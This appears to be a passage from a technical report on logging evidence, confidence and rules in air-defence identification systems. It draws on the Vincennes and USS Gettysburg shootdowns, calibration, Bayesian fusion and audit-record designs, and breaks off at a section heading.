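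Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) relies heavily on magnetic tapes from the radar, the weapons-control computers and the command computers that held the tracks. Navy analysts copied everything except less than 1 per cent of one non-critical tape. They could reconstruct the aircraft's path second by second, along with the button presses at many of the consoles. In their timeline, the investigators underlined every event that came from the tapes to distinguish it from testimony, and warned that they had estimated some of the other times.

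There was much less evidence for the other layers. Analysts could not extract data from the separate display system used by Captain Will Rogers, his chief air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer, so they could not determine what the three officers had done at their consoles. A 19-channel recorder captured radio circuits, including the international distress frequency, but the report's list of recorded circuits does not include internal nets 15 and 16, over which the crew told each other the aircraft's identity and altitude.

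### A reply from the wrong aircraft

Civil and military IFF transponders both reply in Mode III, the ordinary air traffic control mode, while Mode II is military. According to the tapes, Flight 655 replied in Mode III with code 6760 and never in Mode II. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. But about three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

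The investigators traced the probable mistake to a separate IFF indicator at the supervisor's console. Its range gate, the band of distances from which it accepted replies, did not follow a selected aircraft automatically. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate stayed near the airfield while the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply, and that day's weather could have caused *ducting*, in which layers of air trap radio waves and carry them unusually far. The supervisor then attributed the reply to the airliner.

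This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody identified the aircraft that replied. A maintenance check after the shootdown found that one of the 16 phase shifters in the ship's IFF antenna, which help steer its beam, had no output. The analysts judged the fault insignificant, although it could have let in occasional replies from outside the main beam.

The command computer always tied an IFF reply to a track, but the separate indicator sometimes did not. The computer held no Mode II reply for this track, so the crew discussed the most influential piece of identification even though it was never part of the fused track. A log of association decisions could have exposed the error by storing the positions of the gate and the selected aircraft together.

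Soon after the spoken identification, an operator labelled the track "F-14" on a large screen, and the captain's adviser reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander. The commander had no usable real-time data link to check the report. He agreed that the ship could engage the aircraft, but told the crew to give a warning first. The screen label, the radio report and the commander's approval were not independent evidence that the aircraft was an F-14.

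The F-14 identification may have had a second source. Several crew members remembered an earlier F-14 report from the signals intelligence compartment, but the operator there denied making one. The investigators thought the compartment had probably given the first alert. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, qualified this finding when he endorsed the report, citing the operator's denial and the supervisor's confirmation that he had identified the aircraft. A recording of the internal nets might have shown whether the crew had two sources or had counted the same one twice.

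Senior officers also disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was not critical. He reasoned that without the Mode II reply the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Iranian fighters had transmitted no IFF codes during a battle in April. According to Crist's endorsement, the air-warfare team was convinced from the moment of the mistake that it faced an F-14. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the command system's data.

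Crowe's argument about the classification is sound, but he gives too little weight to the label's effect on everything that followed. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two operators judged the track to be a commercial flight. They recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember it, and the report's timeline shows no message passing their view to Vincennes. A log should record such dissent beside the prevailing identification, with the name of whoever received it.

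The ship detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, and the crew had to interpret that as well. It might have counted against a fighter, but Rogers knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. An airliner's weather radar might also have been expected to show up, but the investigators concluded that Flight 655's position and climbing angle had prevented the ship's receivers from picking up its radar, if it was on at all. The lack of detected emissions was therefore compatible with either aircraft.

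### One aircraft, two track numbers

Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474 over Link 11, the data link between the ships. USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computer on Vincennes correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft, adopted 4131 and sent a message over the network to drop 4474.

About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 nautical miles away. An operator on Vincennes then selected 4474 for five seconds. The console data were for an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots.

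The investigators found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 during the engagement, and concluded that no track crossover had occurred. This rules out one kind of computer error, but not the possibility that someone in the room asked about "4474" from memory and received an answer about the other aircraft. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, when its recorded speed was about 380. The similarity to 448 is suggestive but may be a coincidence, and the report does not connect the figures.

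Track numbers make poor identifiers for a log because the network has to reuse them. Each track needs a permanent internal identifier that is never reused, with a list of every network number it carried and the time of each change. Where the record contains speech, an investigator could then work out which aircraft a person meant by a number and which one the console would have shown.

### A climb reported as a descent

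Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. The ship's radar and the aircraft's transponder both showed the climb. The transponder's last altitude reading was 12,900 feet, and the radar measured 13,500 feet at impact. Witnesses on USS Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing.

Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, at about 06:53:45 GMT. Shortly afterwards the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose job included passing on such reports, began announcing that the altitude was decreasing. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. According to the inquiry, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

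Even that interval is less certain than it looks, because the tapes don't establish when the false report was spoken, and the inquiry had to work that out from testimony. Rogers turned the key exactly 20 seconds after 06:53:45, so a longer interval would mean the report came slightly before 06:53:45. One operator thought the aircraft had begun to descend when it was between 25 and 20 nautical miles away, more than a minute before Rogers turned the key.

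The coordinator's console would have shown him a rising altitude. The adviser beside Rogers had the same figure on a small readout in front of him, but relied on his colleagues' reports and didn't check it. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. Rogers had been using his own screen to follow the gunboats, and depended on what the adviser told him.

The U.S. Department of Defense report offers several explanations for the false reports without establishing any of them. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which was falling as the aircraft approached, and listeners may have taken it for the altitude. He may have confused the two figures on his readout. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to distort the data to fit an attack he already expected. The first explanation would call for stricter wording in voice reports, the second for a clearer display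 and the third for different training. A sound recording would have helped greatly to distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account. Crowe observed that it was unclear whether they had reached the same conclusion independently. If they were only repeating what he had said, the crew had made the same mistake as software that counts one measurement twice.

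Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude alone had determined Rogers's decision, given the other uncertainties and the short time available. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Nobody can settle this from the tapes, because they do not show what Rogers believed or how he weighed the altitude. He testified that it was one piece of information among many.

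### The first account and the recorded data

At 07:19 GMT, 25 minutes after the missiles hit, Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. By 14:45 the task force had learned that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai, but its report still referred to a probable F-14. A fuller message from the ship at 16:30 repeated the identification and gave figures that the tapes later contradicted.

| | Ship's message | Recorded data at missile launch |
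|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Mode II code | 1100 | None |
| Mode III code | 6675 | 6760 |
| Type of aircraft | F-14 | None, because Aegis did not identify aircraft types |

At a Pentagon briefing that day, Crowe gave the public much the same account, describing an aircraft descending towards the ship at about 450 knots, outside the commercial air route. According to the recorded data, the airliner was inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, a little over 3 nautical miles from the centre line. Six weeks later Crowe endorsed the report that corrected his account.

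The ship's air controller supervisor remembered reading an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was 6 nautical miles away. The investigators matched this with the altitude recorded 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. The measurement was accurate, but the supervisor had attached it to the wrong moment, and the ship's message gave the same altitude as evidence of an attack. Recording the time with the altitude would have prevented this mistake.

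The false account may not have been a lie. It matched what many of the crew believed, and the data from the tapes, which the Navy's laboratory in Virginia signed for on 6 July, were not yet available. An official who relies on a ship's first message is relying on spoken reports and memory, even if the message contains precise figures. The message should state which figures come from recorded data.

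### USS Gettysburg and faulty equipment

The tapes from Vincennes were useful largely because the main sensors had worked. USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, had much less reliable equipment when it fired at American aircraft over the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. Gettysburg was the air-defence command ship for the carrier Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles.

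As the carrier's aircraft came back to land, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Its two aviators ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to Seck, the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

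Crew members told the Navy's investigators about several kinds of intermittent IFF fault, each of which would have affected a log differently. Sometimes the display showed stale replies, so a position that looked current was old. At other times it failed to show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode, so a friendly aircraft could seem not to be replying. Some replies did not correlate with the network through which the ships shared radar data, a fault that resembles the unattached Mode II reply on Vincennes. An entry that read only "IFF degraded" would not distinguish these cases. The crew would also have needed to know which fault was occurring, because old replies and missing replies mislead in opposite ways.

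Link 16, the data link that should have given the cruiser the positions of friendly aircraft, had been failing for weeks. On the night of the engagement it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., and the cruiser fired at about 11:25 p.m. A status light might therefore have shown a working link when the cruiser fired. But the investigators listed a problem with the position and identity messages that aircraft send over Link 16 among the ship's deficiencies. The log needs to record whether each expected aircraft was reporting its position, because a connected link may still carry nothing useful about a particular jet.

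Other sensors were limited too. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser's reduced coverage was not a fault, so a maintenance log might leave it out, but it matters to an investigator because it gave the crew less time to watch the returning jets and see where they had come from.

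### Who knew that the sensors were failing

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift changed in the cruiser's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared to them as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly.

If the interrogator is broken, a missing IFF reply is no evidence about the aircraft, but an operator who doesn't know about the fault may still count it against the aircraft. The log therefore needs to record sensor health in the same four layers as the track: the equipment's actual condition, the status on each console, what one shift told the next, and what the operators believed. On Gettysburg, the investigators found an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

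The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Some messages between the ships and returning aircraft had gone unacknowledged. A record of the last landing reports the cruiser received, and of any aircraft still unaccounted for, could have shown whether that belief was true.

Displays elsewhere in the strike group may have differed from the cruiser's. At 11:25 p.m. the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, where the system had earlier shown a hostile missile. Somebody then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop. Investigators need the displays and voice circuits of both ships to reconstruct this, because a copy of one "common" picture would hide any difference between the ships' displays.

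The investigators held the cruiser's commanding officer responsible. They judged his decision to fire wrong when "measured against the totality of information available" to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover an accurate understanding of the situation. They did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse, because they thought he could have understood the faults and allowed for them.

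That conclusion depends on evidence about who had reported the faults and to whom. The investigators found that information about the failures had not been passed properly up the chain of command. A fault report that stopped with a technician is less clearly "available" to a captain than one that reached him. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. But information spread across several ships is available to a captain only if someone passes it to him or he has reason to ask for it.

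The Gettysburg investigators used a different standard from Crowe's in 1988. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time", which is the layer of belief. The investigators compared the decision of Gettysburg's captain with information that he had not put together. If Crowe had done the same, the correct altitude on the consoles would have counted more heavily against the decision to fire. The circumstances were different, since Vincennes was in a gun battle and its captain had under four minutes after he learned of the aircraft. Even so, a verdict may depend on which layer an inquiry chooses, so a log has to preserve all of them before anyone knows which standard will apply.

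### What the Navy released

The Navy published the 152-page Gettysburg investigation in December 2025, redacting the names of those responsible and any punishments. Seck reports that many of the conclusions are also missing. Captain Justin Hodges lost his command about a month after the shootdown, but the released version does not name him.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives even less detail. It attributes the incident to a lack of integrated training, "forceful backup" and cohesion, and does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem had also affected other ships, and another said that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

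Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) gives the wording of the finding as neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", while TWZ has "responsible" in place of "reasonable". The two quotations may come from different passages, or one outlet may have miscopied the word. The difference matters because the legal tests for a commander's decision also use "reasonable", so anyone relying on the finding should quote the investigation itself.

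## Recording confidence and how it changed

Provenance shows where each piece of evidence came from. A log must also show how strongly the system took that evidence to support an identification, and how this changed as the aircraft approached. *Confidence* is the number that expresses this support. People easily misread it because an air-defence system calculates several similar-looking numbers that measure different things.

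### Four different numbers

- **Track quality** describes how accurately the system knows an aircraft's position and speed. A very accurate track may have no identity at all.
- **A classification score** comes from software that sorts objects into types, such as "fighter 0.9, airliner 0.1".
- **The probability of hostility** is the chance that the aircraft is hostile, given all the evidence. A fighter may belong to an ally, so a high score for "fighter" does not make this probability high.
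- **Threat priority** ranks aircraft by how urgently the crew should deal with them.

Threat priority is the easiest score to mistake for a probability. *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) calculates threat scores from 26 criteria. One criterion raises the score when information about the target is missing, so that crews don't overlook a poorly observed aircraft. This is a sensible way to direct attention, but it would be dangerous as a test for firing, because a broken sensor would make every aircraft look more hostile. The network's output correlated at about 0.95 with the scores used to train it. Those scores came from earlier studies and from weights on the criteria, so the correlation does not show how often high-scoring aircraft are hostile.

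A log also needs to store each confidence value with the full statement it supports. In DroneShield-AI, a proposed drone-detection system, each detector produced a label and a confidence in that label. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports that three detectors listening to background noise all returned "no drone", and that the software combined these results into a threat score of 0.68 because it treated high confidence in "no drone" as evidence of a drone. The developers fixed the fault, but a log containing only "0.68" would not have revealed it.

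### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 200 objects a score of 0.9 for "fighter", and 150 of them are fighters. It is right 75 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort predictions into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

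ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in band b and N is the total. The band in the example has a gap of 0.15. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result depends on the choice of bands and is sensitive to small test sets. The sensitivity to small test sets matters for air defence because developers probably have few confirmed observations of hostile aircraft.

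A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, T, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. *MUSE* (2026), a study of a radio-sensing classifier, found overconfidence on every dataset tested, and that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by 45 to 70 per cent. A log should therefore record the raw score, the corrected score and the correction used.

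The correction may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration worsened on changed data even where the classifier kept some of its accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and tested them on images that differed in realistic ways, such as coming from a different medical scanner or a new place. For single models, adding a few unrelated images when fitting the correction helped most. But this often worsened calibration on familiar data, and it tended not to help when the researchers averaged several models.

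*When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) found that calibrating uncertainty estimates on familiar data could make them worse on unfamiliar data. None of these studies used military radar, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. But war regularly produces unfamiliar data, from sources such as new types of drone, jamming and airliners far from their usual routes. The log should identify the data used for calibration so that investigators can judge whether the engagement resembled it.

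### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an aircraft is hostile (H) after some evidence (E):

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule applies to "not hostile":

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E):

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The new odds that the aircraft is hostile are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it isn't. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

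A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90 per cent chance of being right for another reason. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains that a classifier's score depends partly on how common each class was in its training data. If half the training examples were hostile, a calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 10 per cent of aircraft are hostile, the initial odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 gives even odds, so the correct probability is 50 per cent.

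### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A battery detects an unidentified aircraft in airspace where 10 per cent of such aircraft are hostile. The system recommends firing when its confidence that the aircraft is hostile reaches 85 per cent. Four pieces of evidence arrive in turn.

| Evidence | Ratio | Original calculation | If the aircraft was climbing | If the IFF interrogator was faulty |
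|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| No IFF reply | 3 | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Inbound heading | 2 | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| No radio reply | 2 | 57% | 57% | 31% |
| Reported descent | 6 | 89% | 29% | 73% |

The starting odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 3, 2, 2 and 6 gives odds of 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89 per cent. The system recommends firing.

If the descent report was false, as on Vincennes, and the aircraft was climbing, the climb has a ratio of 0.3 and the final probability is 29 per cent. If instead the descent was real but the interrogator was broken, the missing reply has a ratio of 1 and the final probability is 73 per cent. Correcting either error would have kept the system below its threshold, and correcting both would have reduced the probability to 12 per cent.

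A log containing only "89 per cent hostile" hides both errors, because it would look the same if all the evidence had been sound. If the log records each step, an investigator can see that the descent took the figure over the threshold and can check the descent against radar data. The interrogator's fault is harder to find because the missing reply caused only a modest rise early on. To find it, the investigator has to compare that step with the sensor-health record.

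The result depends on the assumptions as well as the evidence. If the descent had a ratio of 4 instead of 6, the result would be 84 per cent, just below the threshold. If 5 per cent of unidentified aircraft were hostile instead of 10, the result would be 79 per cent. The log therefore has to record the prior and the ratios, and investigators should ask where they came from.

### Evidence that is not independent

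Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both among hostile aircraft and among other aircraft. Often they aren't. An electrical failure can silence an airliner's transponder and radio together, so the second silence adds little to the first. An airliner landing near the defended site will be both inbound and descending, so those two observations are also linked.

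Suppose 80 per cent of aircraft that do not answer IFF also fail to answer the radio, and this rate is the same for hostile and non-hostile aircraft. Once the system has counted the missing IFF reply, the radio silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 2. The final probability falls from 89 to 80 per cent, and the system no longer recommends firing, even though every observation was correct.

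NATO's identification data combining process uses Bayes' rule to combine evidence from several sources. Stroscher and Schneider explain in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* that the multiplication in this process relies on the evidence being conditionally independent. The contents list of the 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, the standard for the process, includes chapters on dependencies and data exchange but none on keeping a log. That edition has since been superseded. A log should show which items of evidence the software treated as independent and any adjustment it made for overlap.

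### A probability and a recommended label

Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes how an Airbus system applies the NATO process. For each source, a table gives the probability that each kind of object would produce a particular report. The software multiplies the values from different sources and applies a prior called the force mix ratio, the expected share of each kind of object in the area. It also warns operators when sources contradict each other. Those warnings belong in the log because a probability of 50 per cent can result from weak evidence or from strong but conflicting evidence.

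The software then converts the probabilities into a label such as "friend" or "hostile" using a table of losses, which are numbers for how bad each mistake would be. In an invented example, calling an enemy "friend" has a loss of 10 and calling a non-enemy "hostile" has a loss of 5. If the probability of an enemy is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for "friend" and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for "hostile". The system recommends "hostile" because its expected loss is lower, although the aircraft is probably not an enemy. Different alert states can have different loss tables, so the same evidence may produce a different label when the alert state changes. The log should therefore record the probabilities and the loss table as well as the label.

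Bodenmüller notes that data links such as Link 16 exchange only final identifications, so the receiving unit can't assess their basis. He prefers to send the underlying likelihoods, which would also make a better log. But his system uses image-recognition software that includes a neural network, and it feeds the software's output directly into the calculation. This is sound only if the output is well calibrated and the classes were equally common in training. Otherwise the frequencies in the training data distort the result.

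### What each entry should contain

The following list is a synthesis from these sources of error. For each change in confidence, the log should store:

- the time, and the probability before and after the change;
- the evidence that caused the change, its likelihood ratio and a link to its provenance;
- the exact inputs, and the versions of the model and its calibration;
- the prior, and the threshold in force (whoever had the authority to set it);
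- the probabilities of rival hypotheses.

In the worked example, the last entry might read: "Hostile 57 to 89 per cent. Cause: reported descent, ratio 6. Source: voice, no radar value attached. Threshold of 85 per cent crossed." An investigator reading this would know within seconds to check the altitude.

Rival hypotheses are necessary because "not hostile" covers very different cases. A crew would make different checks for an airliner than for an allied fighter with a broken transponder. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarises studies of experienced US Navy air-defence personnel. Participants first formed a hypothesis about the type of aircraft, and this determined which of 18 kinds of evidence they considered. They typically used 6 to 13 of these.

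The researchers found that participants fitted conflicting data into their hypothesis, and found no sign that they abandoned it. In about 36 per cent of cases with unexpected data, participants offered an explanation. If the log stored only the leading hypothesis, investigators could not see how plausible an alternative had been when the crew dismissed it.

Liebhaber and Feher proposed a display showing the evidence for and against a threat rating, and officers asked for it to show the rating's history too. The officers preferred "high", "medium" and "low" to numbers, which they thought implied a false precision. If a system displays these words instead of numbers, its log must keep both the word shown and the underlying number.

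### Every update or only significant changes

A system may recalculate its confidence several times a second. Saving every update preserves the full history but produces a long log in which most entries barely differ. Saving only significant changes produces a log that people can read, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as significant.

Suppose the system in the worked example saves only changes of at least 20 percentage points. If it compares each figure with the one before, it will save only the rise to 89 per cent at the descent. If it compares each figure with the last saved one, it will also save the rise to 40 per cent when the heading arrives. Under either rule, no entry mentions the missing IFF reply, which was one of the two errors.

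Percentage points are also a poor measure near certainty. A rise from 98 to 99.5 per cent is 1.5 points, but the odds increase about fourfold. A rule based on size alone would also omit a check that left confidence unchanged, even though a reviewer needs to know that the crew made it.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a ground station. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) estimates that a warehouse robot making ten decisions a second would produce 70 to 175 megabytes of detailed records an hour. If each of 100 tracks needed as much, the total would be 7 to 17.5 gigabytes an hour, so a few terabytes would hold several days of records.

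It is therefore better to save every update in the background and build a shorter log from those updates. The shorter log should contain every new piece of evidence, whatever its effect, and every threshold crossing. It should also contain any change in the leading hypothesis, sensor health or software, and any identity an operator entered by hand.

### Explaining a neural network's score

In the worked example, the ratios are part of the calculation, so the log can record exactly what each piece of evidence contributed. A neural network that converts radar data into a score of 0.89 doesn't show how much each input contributed. *Attribution methods* estimate these contributions by assigning each input a share of the score. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates how much the output changes on average when an input is added to different combinations of the others.

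An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the network did, rather than what a person would find plausible. Researchers do not agree on how to measure this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several tests that are not equivalent. One removes the inputs with the largest shares and measures how far the score falls. Another checks that the shares add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, which some methods guarantee by design. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single measure is neutral between families of methods. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that a method can do badly on stability tests because of weaknesses in the network rather than in the method.

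More direct experiments give limited support to these methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a network and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered correlated with the measured effects at only 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups. The paper found no significant correlation for the direction of the effects.

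A radar classifier might behave differently, but if the result carried over, an attribution could correctly show that altitude was important and still be wrong about whether it raised or lowered the score. In a case like Vincennes, investigators would most need to know the direction of the effect. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines a subtler problem, in which an attribution matches the network's output but relies on a different internal computation from the network's.

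Investigators can avoid part of this difficulty by rerunning the network on its stored inputs, with the descent changed to a climb, and checking the new score. This tests the network itself, but the altered combination of inputs may be unlike anything in its training data. Attributions that the crew saw are still worth storing because they were part of the information behind the decision. The log should label them as estimates.

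### An audit record from robotics

Temel's paper proposes a more complete record for robots, called TRACE. Every decision produces an entry with six parts:

T = ⟨t, E, B, a*, δ, flags⟩

Each log entry records the time, t, and the detected objects, E, with confidence values for each object and the sensors that produced them. B contains what the robot inferred from those objects, with probabilities. The entry also records the chosen action, a*, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it. The difference between intended and actual behaviour is δ, and flags mark discrepancies.

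In Temel's example, a robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 metres away, and the log recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. An air-defence log could record a similar condition. In the worked example, the system would not have recommended firing if the ratio for the altitude evidence had been below 4.25.

Temel also defines *evidence traceability*, which measures how much of a decision the log connects to sensor data:

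ET(d) = factors in decision d with a documented link to a sensor reading / all factors in decision d

If three of the four pieces of evidence in the worked example had such links and the descent came only from a voice report, the score would be 75 per cent. The gap would usefully draw attention to the altitude. But the score measures only whether links exist, not whether the evidence is sound. The missing IFF reply would count as traceable even if the interrogator was broken, because the log would link it to a real reading.

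Temel tested TRACE in a simulated 50-by-30-metre warehouse. The test covered 100 decisions in each of five scenarios, including a pedestrian crossing the robot's path and a forklift on a collision course. The simulation introduced faults at fixed rates, such as an unavailable camera in 12 per cent of cases and a corrupted evidence link in 3 per cent. Evidence traceability averaged 98.6 per cent and ranged from 96.4 per cent in the clear-path scenario to 100 per cent in the forklift scenario. Recording took about 0.12 milliseconds per decision.

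These results show that the design can work in software, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in the field. The scores depend heavily on the fault rates that Temel chose. The paper compares TRACE with SHAP and other methods, but Temel did not run those methods and estimated their scores from their design. Some figures also conflict. The paper reports that investigators could reconstruct 98.1 per cent of decisions, yet it counts 23 of 500 as not fully reconstructable, which would make the figure 95.4 per cent.

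"Reconstructable" here means only that the log contains an action, its alternatives and a reason. Temel acknowledges that the test did not establish whether investigators would find the records useful. To find out, researchers would have to give people the logs, ask them to explain the decisions and compare their answers with what the system had done.

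## Recording the rules applied and the officer who authorised fire

Before a unit may fire at a confidence of 89 per cent, a rule has to state what the unit may do at that level, and a person has to have the authority to apply the rule or let a machine apply it. Both are hard to record, because several sets of rules govern the same shot and several people may help to authorise it.

### Six layers of rule

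The division below is a synthesis, and the examples are invented.

| Layer | Who usually sets it | Example | What the log should identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | States | Take feasible precautions | Any legal guidance the unit had received |
| Rules of engagement | Governments and senior commanders | Fire is permitted in self-defence | Document, update number, time of receipt |
| Identification criteria | The theatre's air-defence commander | No IFF reply and outside every air corridor: "hostile" | Version, and the steps that led to the label |
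| Weapons control status | An air-defence commander | Weapons Tight in the northern sector until 06:00 | Status, area, period, issuer |
| System settings | Battalion staff and crew | Automatic mode on, launchers on standby | Every setting that affects classification or launch |
| Software version | Manufacturer and programme office | Flight profiles that count as a missile | Version of the program and of its data files |

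The layers of rules change at different speeds. Treaty law may stay the same for decades, while a commander can change the control status several times in one night. An entry that reads "fired under the rules of engagement" is therefore of little use to an investigator.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2007), an American doctrine manual, allows commanders at every level to issue rules of engagement, but these can't be less restrictive than a superior's. The air-defence commander draws up an identification matrix, a set of logical steps for sorting tracks into friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown. Changes reach units through special instructions in the air tasking order and through numbered updates. A battery that missed the latest update may follow a rule that its headquarters has already withdrawn, so the log needs to record when each version was issued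 and when the unit received and loaded it. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* mentions a new edition of the joint manual from April 2023, so the 2007 text is better evidence about the period of the Patriot shootdowns than about current practice.

The same label can also mean different things to different forces. Under the American definitions in Wallen's 1984 study, Weapons Hold let a unit fire in self-defence or when the asset it defended was under attack. The British Ministry of Defence's *Joint Air Defence* (2003), withdrawn in 2019, allowed fire under Weapons Hold only in self-defence or on a formal order. In a coalition, the log should store the definition with the label.

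The British manual also separated the general status from orders about particular targets. "Engage" directed a unit to fire at a designated target whatever the status. "Hold fire" and "cease fire" both stopped new launches, but "hold fire" also required the unit to destroy missiles already in flight, while "cease fire" let them continue. A log entry such as "ordered to stop" would not show whether the crew should have destroyed a missile already in flight.

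### What a rule entry must contain

For each rule, the entry should record the version in force, every condition tested, the values found, and any exceptions and overrides. In the following invented example, software classifies a track as an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on a radar's emissions, if the track meets four conditions at once.

| Condition | Threshold | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
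| Speed | Above 200 metres per second | 240 metres per second | Met |
| Descent | Steeper than 3 degrees | 4 degrees | Met |
| Course | Passes within 5 km of the radar | 2 km | Met |
| IFF | No valid reply in Mode 1 or Mode 4 | Mode 4: no reply. Mode 1: codes not loaded | Undetermined |

The rule requires all four conditions, so its correct result is also "undetermined". If the software allows only "yes" or "no" and treats an untested condition as met, it will classify the track as a missile. Designers may have a good reason for that default, since a unit under attack can't wait for complete information. The log must still show that the software assumed the condition was met without measuring it.

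The entry should also state when the track first met each condition and for how long. If an aircraft matches a missile's profile for four seconds while turning, the match is weaker evidence than one lasting a minute.

The log should record exceptions to a rule even when they don't change the outcome. For example, a rule might exempt aircraft inside a safe-return corridor. Unless the log shows that the software checked the corridor, an investigator can't tell whether the exception didn't apply or the software failed to check it. When a person overrides the software by changing a classification, suppressing a rule or acting against a recommendation, the log should record the person's role, the reason, and the values before and after. It should also show whether the software restores its own classification at the next update.

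The Joint Chiefs' manual describes *formation assessment*, in which a unit gives one aircraft's identity to others flying close to it. Its example uses distances of 3 nautical miles and 5,000 feet. Units that use different distances may disagree about which aircraft are hostile, and the manual warns that this can protect an enemy aircraft or lead a unit to fire on a friendly one. The log should therefore record that the identity was inherited, which track it came from, and the distances applied.

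### Why "rule satisfied" is not a legal finding

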